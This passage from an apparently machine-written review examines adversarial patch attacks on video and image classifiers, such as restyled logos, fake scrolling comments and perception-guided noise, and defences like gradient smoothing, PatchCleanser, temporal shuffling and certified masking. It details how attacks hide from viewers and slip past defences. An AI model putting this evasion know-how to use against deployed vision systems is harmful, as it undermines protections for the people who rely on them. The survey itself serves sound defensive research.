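The norm depends only on how much the pixel values changed. STDE's patches covered 4.1% of the video in the matching untargeted attack, and the comments covered 6.3%. Dividing each error by the area covered gives a typical change of about 54 out of 255 inside the rectangles and 83 inside the comments. Both are plainly visible. The comments changed the pixels more because white text is far from most pixel values, while STDE fills its rectangles with ordinary footage.

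The two error measures also do not match. A PSNR of 34.0 corresponds to a mean squared error of about 26, not 120. Averaging PSNR over many videos can produce this mismatch if a few have much larger errors than the rest, so the average of 34.0 probably understates the error in STDE's worst cases.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two pictures, often 7 by 7 pixels, and averages the results. For one window it is the product of three terms:

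brightness: (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)

contrast: (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

structure: (σ₁₂ + C₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₃)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average pixel values in the two windows, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, σ₁₂ is their covariance, and the C terms are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1.

The shape of a patch therefore affects its score. In a frame of 112 by 112 pixels, a 22-by-22 square touches about 7% of the 7-by-7 windows. Three separate lines, each 2 by 80 pixels, cover almost the same area but touch about 18%. Thin lettering likewise spreads its changes over more windows than a rectangle of similar area.

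None of these terms depends on what the viewer expects to see. People on a site such as Bilibili see scrolling comments all the time and may ignore them, but they are not used to seeing a rectangle of billiards footage on a surfing video. The viewers who rated STDE's videos for Cao, Li and colleagues found them much less natural than clean ones, despite the good scores here. Jiang and colleagues didn't ask any viewers, so it is unknown whether viewers would prefer the comments. Jiang and colleagues also scored the pictures with measures that don't reflect the flicker of patches that appear only in key frames.

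Sen and colleagues also tested SSIM in their experiment. The SSIM values of changes that were just noticeable to people differed clearly between types of change, so no single threshold could separate visible changes from invisible ones. The same was true of distances between a network's internal representations of the images.

Newer measures learn from data to match human judgement. The best known is LPIPS, which compares how a trained network responds to the two images. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) starts with cases where a measure matches human judgement about which of two pictures is closer to a reference. Adding imperceptible noise then often reverses the measure's ranking but not people's. A good score is therefore weak evidence that people will not notice the changes if the attacker optimised the video for that same score.

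### What viewers said about restyled logos

Tang, Cao and colleagues tested SLA on people. For their first two studies, they recruited 100 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 for each study. All were native English speakers with an approval rate of at least 95% for earlier work. Each study used 30 videos from UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400, half of them clean and half attacked.

In the first study, participants rated how natural each video looked, from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (very natural), without knowing which had been attacked. Clean and attacked videos received similar ratings on all three datasets, with the clean ones rated slightly higher.

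In the second, participants saw a clean video beside its attacked version, knowing which was which, and rated how much the attack affected the meaning, from 1 (very affected) to 5 (very unaffected). More than half of the attacked videos in each dataset got a 5, and on UCF-101 more than 60% did. Fewer than 20% of the attacked videos from UCF-101 and HMDB-51, and fewer than 30% from Kinetics-400, showed some effect on meaning.

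A third study measured noticing more directly. Each participant watched 20 videos with a logo near a corner, 20 with a logo in the centre and 20 clean ones, then rated how hard it was to notice "an anomalous element" and how much the element disturbed their understanding.

| Logo position | Difficulty of noticing, 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard) | Disturbance, 1 (none) to 5 (severe) |
|---|---|---|
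| Near a corner | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Centre | 2.7 | 3.8 |

This is good evidence that a logo near a corner is less conspicuous than one in the centre, but weaker evidence that people miss the corner logo. Tang, Cao and colleagues don't report the ratings for the 20 clean videos. People couldn't tell the difference if those also averaged about 4.2, but often could if they averaged 4.9. The paper also omits the number of participants in this study and the spread of their ratings.

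The first study doesn't measure whether viewers notice the logo. A viewer can see a logo clearly and still find the video natural, because many real videos carry logos. A natural-looking video would be enough for an attacker who relies on disguise, but the paper presents the studies as a test of imperceptibility. Each of the first two studies used only 15 attacked videos, and the paper doesn't report whether they came from targeted attacks, which add much stronger noise to the logo than untargeted ones.

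The studies also lack the most useful comparison, an ordinary logo of the same size in the same corner. If viewers rated the ordinary and adversarial logos alike, the restyling and noise would have added nothing suspicious. Without this comparison, the results could reflect people's tolerance of any small logo.

### Choosing a place where noise is hard to see

The still-image method IAP puts a model of human vision into the attack itself. Dutta and Zhang begin by estimating how sensitive people are to a change at each pixel:

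sensitivity = 1 / (√(smaller of σ_h and σ_v) + λ)

Here σ_h and σ_v measure how much neighbouring pixels vary horizontally and vertically, and λ is a small constant. In a textured area, both σ values are large, so the sensitivity is low. Along a horizontal edge, such as the top of a wall, the pixels vary vertically but hardly vary horizontally. Taking the smaller value gives the edge a high sensitivity, so the attack avoids it.

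A second map shows which areas the model relies on for the correct label. The attack divides this map by the sensitivity, adds up the result inside each possible patch position, and picks the position with the highest total. This tends to select a region that the model relies on but that is textured enough to hide changes.

It then optimises the noise with a loss that favours the target label and penalises visibility, measured as the average of sensitivity × absolute change inside the patch. Each step scales a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same factor, so a brown pixel with values of 100, 50 and 20 might become 110, 55 and 22. The pixel gets lighter or darker but keeps its basic colour. The steps are larger where the sensitivity is lower.

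IAP does not limit the size of the change. Dutta and Zhang compared it with the bounded patch described earlier, which covered the same share of the image. The fooling rates and SSIM scores below are for targeted attacks on ResNet-50.

| | Bounded patch | IAP |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change allowed | 16 out of 255 | No limit |
| Fooling rate | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| SSIM inside the patch | 0.79 | 0.94 |
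| Viewers picked out the altered image | 94.5% | 4.2% |

The last row comes from the study with 28 viewers, all of whom had a background in machine learning. Each saw 20 pairs of clean and altered images, ten for each attack, and could answer that the left image was altered, the right one was altered, both looked clean, or both looked altered. For IAP, 4.2% is about 12 correct answers out of 280.

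People nearly always saw the patch with a norm limit and hardly ever saw IAP, which had none, but this doesn't show that IAP's model of vision was the reason. Dutta and Zhang report the error inside the patch relative to the strength of the picture. If the patches covered areas of similar brightness, IAP's noise was also weaker on average, with a mean squared change about half that of the bounded patch on ResNet-50 and about a quarter on Swin Transformer Tiny. Giving both attacks the same mean squared change would separate the effect of the vision model from that of weaker noise.

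Allowing the answer "both look clean" may also have lowered the detection rate, since a viewer with a faint suspicion could choose it. A stricter test would make viewers pick one image in each pair and compare their accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

A larger patch can be less noticeable than a smaller one if its noise blends into the picture. When IAP attacked Swin Transformer Base, enlarging the patch from 2% to 14% of the image raised the fooling rate from 72.2% to 99.4%. It also improved the image-quality scores inside the patch, because the attack could spread the noise more thinly.

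IAP would need additions to work on video. Texture moves, so a patch that covers a leafy tree in one frame may cover open sky ten frames later. The attack would have to follow a textured object, or add up how visible the patch would be at each position over the whole clip. It would also need a map of which regions and frames a video classifier relies on.

The noise would need a penalty for change over time, too. Pony and colleagues' roughness penalty isn't quite right for this, because its value is lowest for a pattern that stays fixed on the screen. When the camera moves, such a pattern would look like dirt on the lens. A better penalty would compare the noise in each frame with the previous frame's noise after shifting it along with the scene:

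time penalty = average of |δₜ − shifted δₜ₋₁|

This measure uses the shifting step from the warping error but applies it only to the noise, so errors in predicting the original video don't count. It would be large whenever a patch appeared or disappeared, which would discourage the use of scattered key frames. Choosing its weight relative to the sensitivity map would take an experiment on human vision like that of Sen and colleagues, using moving clips, in which viewers adjust the strength, size and duration of a patch until they can just see it.

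## Do small or faint patches escape automated defences?

An automated defence may detect a patch that people overlook but miss one that they notice immediately. Each defence relies on some property of the attack, so a patch without that property can get through.

| Defence | What it relies on | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The attack resembles those used in training | Patches of a different size, strength or shape |
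| Gradient smoothing | The patch has sharper local texture than the scene | Smooth patches, ordinary footage, faint noise |
| Masking | One mask can hide the whole patch | Scattered patches, or a patch larger than the mask |
| Temporal checks | The patch disagrees with neighbouring frames | A logo that stays in place |
| Temporal shuffling | The noise depends on the order of the frames | The same noise in every frame |

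Making a patch faint doesn't protect it against masking, because a mask hides a faint patch as completely as a bright one. Patching only a few frames reduces what gradient smoothing can detect, but makes the patch easier to detect by comparing frames over time.

### Training the model on attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. The model learns to resist that kind of change, usually noise within a set norm budget. Tang, Cao and colleagues note that the method works against norm-limited noise but does poorly against unrestricted changes. A model trained on changes of up to 4 out of 255 across the frame has not been trained on small regions that change by 80.

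Adversarial training on patches can help a classifier resist them, but it can also reduce accuracy on clean images. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) tested this on satellite and aerial images with patches covering 9% of the picture. Without a defence, the classifier's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 3.0% under attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 71.8% but cut accuracy on clean images to 83.9%.

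Chen and colleagues consider adversarial training difficult to apply to video. Lo and Patel's 2020 defence applies it by replacing each normalisation layer of a video classifier with three and training the network to switch between them, which requires retraining the whole classifier.

For robot models, Xu, Koh and colleagues retrain only the visual encoder. Their method generates new EDPA patches during training and regularly restarts them from random pixels, so the encoder doesn't adapt to one pattern. It trains the encoder to represent an attacked image much like the clean one, while keeping its output for clean images close to what it was before retraining. They report that OpenVLA then better resisted EDPA and earlier untargeted patches.

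### Smoothing out sharp texture

Local gradient smoothing looks for blocks of an image where neighbouring pixels differ sharply and suppresses the values there, which makes it suited to patches of colourful noise. The method was developed for still images, and Chen and colleagues applied it to each frame separately. The table gives the fooling rates for their bullet-screen comments and for a white square.

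| Dataset | Classifier | Comments: no defence | Comments: smoothing | Square: no defence | Square: smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | C3D | 90.1% | 67.9% | 73.3% | 54.2% |
| UCF-101 | LRCN | 99.5% | 81.7% | 97.4% | 75.5% |
| UCF-101 | I3D-Slow | 96.5% | 84.7% | 92.1% | 65.0% |
| HMDB-51 | C3D | 91.2% | 70.7% | 92.2% | 59.8% |
| HMDB-51 | LRCN | 99.0% | 88.3% | 96.9% | 75.5% |
| HMDB-51 | I3D-Slow | 99.0% | 93.9% | 100% | 67.3% |

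The comments did better than the square in all six comparisons under the defence. In five of them, the square also lost more percentage points to the defence, up to 33. The exception was C3D on UCF-101, where the comments lost slightly more points than the square but had started with a large lead.

That is surprising, because a white square has no texture inside its edges, while lettering is full of sharp edges. The comments may remain effective because they are scattered, so some still affect the model when the defence weakens others.

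Jiang and colleagues tested STDE against gradient smoothing and digital watermarking, a defence that treats the patch as a watermark and tries to remove it. STDE still succeeded on 98% to 100% of videos. Its patches contain ordinary footage, so they have no unusual texture for either defence to detect.

STDE's patch area is again more informative than its success rate. The patch areas and query counts varied with the defence, which suggests that Jiang and colleagues reran the attack on each defended model. If so, the area shows how much protection each defence gave.

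| Classifier | Goal | Area, no defence | Area, smoothing | Area, watermarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | Untargeted | 4.06% | 2.96% | 4.00% |
| Non-local | Untargeted | 0.70% | 0.62% | 0.63% |
| TPN | Untargeted | 3.64% | 2.64% | 3.33% |
| C3D | Targeted | 18.70% | 19.00% | 18.96% |
| Non-local | Targeted | 9.33% | 9.02% | 12.45% |
| TPN | Targeted | 9.41% | 8.59% | 10.15% |

Gradient smoothing made untargeted attacks easier, reducing the patch area they needed by about a quarter for C3D and TPN. Jiang and colleagues explain that both gradient smoothing and watermark removal damaged the clean video, which helped the attack. Watermark removal gave some protection against targeted attacks, mainly for the Non-local model, where the patches had to be a third larger.

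An attacker who knows about gradient smoothing can also make the patch smoother. *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on still images from ImageNet. With the defence in place, the model recognised 59.1% of attacked objects, but this fell to 19.8% when the attacker added a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels.

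PatchZero replaces the fixed rule about texture with a trained detector. The detector marks each pixel that seems to belong to a patch, and the defence fills those pixels with the dataset's average colour. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under a standard attack with patches covering 2% of the image from 14.4% to 75.6%, and it hardly changed accuracy on clean images. When the attacker also used the detector's gradients, accuracy was 55.5%, even though Xu, Xiao and colleagues had trained the detector against such attacks.

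PatchZero was also tested on UCF-101 with patches covering 5% and 10% of the frame at a fixed position, with little reported loss of accuracy on clean video. But the detector relies on patches having textures and colours unlike those of natural images, so it may miss a restyled logo or a rectangle of real footage. Tang, Cao and colleagues add that filling in the marked pixels could cause new errors.

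Chen and colleagues suggest using text-removal software against fake comments, but it would probably remove genuine captions too, which matters if the model needs to read them. Dutta and Zhang report that their IAP patches, which few viewers noticed, also got past several defences for still images.

### Covering the patch with masks

*PatchCleanser* (2021) works with any image classifier and doesn't need to recognise the patch. It needs only an upper limit on the patch's size, which it uses to choose a set of masks. At least one mask must hide the whole patch, wherever the attacker puts it. The defence then does the following:

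1. It covers the image with one mask at a time and classifies each masked copy.
2. If all the copies get the same label, it returns that label.
3. If they disagree, it takes each copy with a minority label and adds every possible second mask in turn.
4. If a minority label stays the same under every second mask, it returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a picture of a dog "toaster". A copy of the picture in which a mask hides the patch gets the label "dog", and adding a second mask shouldn't change that. A copy labelled "toaster" still shows the patch, so its label should change when a second mask covers the patch. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch within the size limit can change the final answer.

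On video, the defender could put each mask in the same place in every frame. That would cover a fixed logo, but not four scattered comments or an STDE patch that changes position between frames. Choosing a separate mask position for each frame isn't practical, because with 36 positions per frame, a 16-frame clip has about 8 × 10²⁴ combinations.

A small logo that stays near a corner should therefore be one of the easiest patches for masks to stop. Cao and colleagues extended PatchCleanser and gradient smoothing to video and tested LogoStyleFool against both. Its fooling rates, averaged over targeted and untargeted attacks, were 39% to 55% with a defence and about 62% to 87% without one. PatchCleanser wasn't consistently better than gradient smoothing.

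Tang, Cao and colleagues ran a similar test with their later logo attack, SLA, and added temporal shuffling, a defence that reorders the frames. The table shows their results averaged across two models (C3D and I3D) and three datasets (UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400). Adv-watermark is an attack that uses a partly transparent watermark.

| Attack | Gradient smoothing | PatchCleanser | Temporal shuffling |
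|---|---|---|---|
| SLA | 50% | 52% | 59% |
| Bullet-screen comments | 43% | 45% | 43% |
| PatchAttack | 43% | 41% | 42% |
| Adv-watermark | 35% | 41% | 58% |
| Sparse-RS | 29% | 41% | 38% |

SLA's individual results ranged from 42.0% to 62.5%, and it had the highest fooling rate in 14 of the 18 tests. Gradient smoothing worked best against Sparse-RS, whose random colours create the sharp local contrast that the defence targets.

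It's hard to tell from either paper how many attacks the defences stopped. In the LogoStyleFool tests, Adv-watermark fooled C3D on UCF-101 in 2% of targeted and 46% of untargeted attacks without a defence, an average of 24%, but its reported average under gradient smoothing was 41%. The defence may have caused errors of its own by damaging the video, or the percentages under defence may count only videos that had already fooled the undefended model. In the second case, the starting point for LogoStyleFool would be 100% rather than 62% to 87%, and the defences would have stopped about half of the successful attacks.

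The same problem affects the evidence on LogoStyleFool's noise stage. Cao and colleagues found that the average fooling rate under the defences rose to over 58% when they left this stage out. They conclude that the noise makes the attack stronger but easier to stop, since the restyled logo is smoother without it. However, the logo alone had an average fooling rate of only about 43% to 57% with no defence. The conclusion is plausible, but most targeted attacks depend on the noise, so an attacker who wants a particular label can't simply drop it.

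The results also do not show that PatchCleanser's guarantee failed. The logos could cover up to about 8% of the frame, and a mask smaller than the logo would leave part of it visible. C3D and I3D may also mislabel masked clips even without an attack, especially if they were not trained on masked clips.

### Comparing and reordering frames

Temporal shuffling is a defence developed for video. According to *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), action classifiers tolerate changes in frame order, but adversarial noise made for one order stops working in another. The defence shuffles the video in short groups of frames to preserve local motion, repeats this several times, and combines the model's predictions.

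Shuffling the frames does not separate a fixed logo from the scene, because if the noise is the same and in the same place in every frame, reordering them leaves the patch unchanged. Tang, Cao and colleagues give this as the reason shuffling was less effective against SLA. Scrolling comments change position from frame to frame, so shuffling disrupts their movement but leaves the text visible.

Newer tests suggest that shuffling also does little against full-frame noise. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) combines 30 video classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences in one test system. On 100 Kinetics-400 videos, a standard gradient attack limited to 8 out of 255 reduced accuracy to 5.2%. Shuffling raised it only to 5.3%, while rotating the frames raised it to 14.0%. Shuffling helped more against another attack, raising accuracy from 9.2% to 24.9%. None of the 10 defences is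 specific to patches.

Plinskiy and colleagues also tested a temporal median, which replaces each pixel with the middle value from neighbouring frames. Against the standard attack, it lowered accuracy from 5.2% to 3.8%. A median may work better on a patch that appears briefly. If a pixel has the values 120, 255 and 120 in three successive frames, the median is 120 and the bright patch disappears. A logo with the value 255 in all three frames would not change.

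AdvIT, a 2019 detector that Cao and colleagues cite, looks for frames that are inconsistent with their neighbours. It is likely to flag a key-frame patch like STDE's but miss a fixed logo. The papers on STDE, LogoStyleFool and SLA report no tests of either kind of patch against such a detector.

Themis, a defence by Han, Hu and colleagues, tracks patches through video. It protects object detectors, which find people or cars in each frame, rather than action classifiers. It relies on the finding that the strongest responses in the network's first layer tend to cluster together when an image contains a patch. These responses formed a single cluster in about 86% of patched images, whereas about 80% of clean images had more than three clusters.

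Themis covers suspicious regions one at a time and checks whether the model's answer changes. To save time, it searches only selected frames and uses optical flow to follow the patch through the others. In videos of people wearing adversarial T-shirts, the model detected 4.4% of the people without Themis and more than 93.8% with it. Searching every frame multiplied processing time by 3.3, while tracking with a neural flow estimator increased it by 16% to 25%.

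Han, Hu and colleagues also tested whether a patch could hide from Themis by provoking weaker responses in the first layer. On still images, the strongest version of this attack reduced Themis's accuracy at telling whether a patch was present to 82.1%, but the attack then succeeded only 7.9% of the time. In this test, a patch couldn't evade Themis by weakening these responses without losing most of its effect.

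Scattered comments would be harder for Themis to detect, since it looks for one compact region. A patch that appears only between two searched frames could also escape, because Themis would have no earlier position to track it from. Neither case was tested.

*VideoPure* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy data into realistic data, to clean a video before classification. This should work better at removing faint noise than at removing a logo or caption that looks like a normal part of the scene.

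### What a certificate guarantees

A defence that stops today's attacks may fail against a new one. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a given kind can change the model's answer for a particular input. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and that have such a proof. For patches, the proof normally covers a single patch up to a fixed size, with any pixel values and in any position.

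*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with PatchCleanser on ImageNet. The table gives results for the same type of network, a vision transformer, which labelled 84.8% of clean images correctly without a defence.

| Patch, share of image | CertMask: clean accuracy | CertMask: certified | PatchCleanser: clean accuracy | PatchCleanser: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 77.6% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
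| 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 84.5% | 74.0% | 83.8% | 59.0% |

Both methods reduce clean accuracy by at most one percentage point, far less than older certified defences do. In the same comparison, one version of PatchGuard labelled only 43.6% of clean images correctly and certified 15.7% against a 2% patch.

CertMask uses one round of masks instead of two, arranged so that, in these tests, exactly six hide any possible patch completely. If the labels disagree and one appears exactly six times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

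This voting rule seems vulnerable when a mask hides only part of the patch. Suppose there are 20 masked copies, and the six with the patch fully hidden are correctly labelled "dog". If the other 14 are labelled "toaster", the rule correctly returns "dog". But a seventh mask might hide enough of the patch for that copy to be labelled "dog" too. No label then appears exactly six times, and the rule returns "toaster". An attacker who knows the rule could aim for this result. PatchCleanser's second round of masks handles such cases, so its lower figures are the safer guarantee.

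The masks also take computing time. By the formula in the CertMask paper, hiding a 2% patch six times over in a 224-by-224 image, with masks 48 pixels wide, means the model has to classify 1,176 masked copies. Hiding the patch only once takes 196 copies, but clean accuracy is lower. In a test with 3% patches, it was 82.0%, compared with 84.5% for six-fold coverage.

After a model is deployed, *MRCert* (2026) uses masks to certify inputs that already contain a patch. But published certificates for patches in video are hard to find, and Lyu and colleagues name video as a direction for future work. The simplest extension would put the same mask in every frame to protect against a patch that never moves. With CertMask's settings for a 2% patch, this would require running the video classifier 1,176 times per clip, and it still wouldn't protect against scrolling comments or patches that jump between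 frames.
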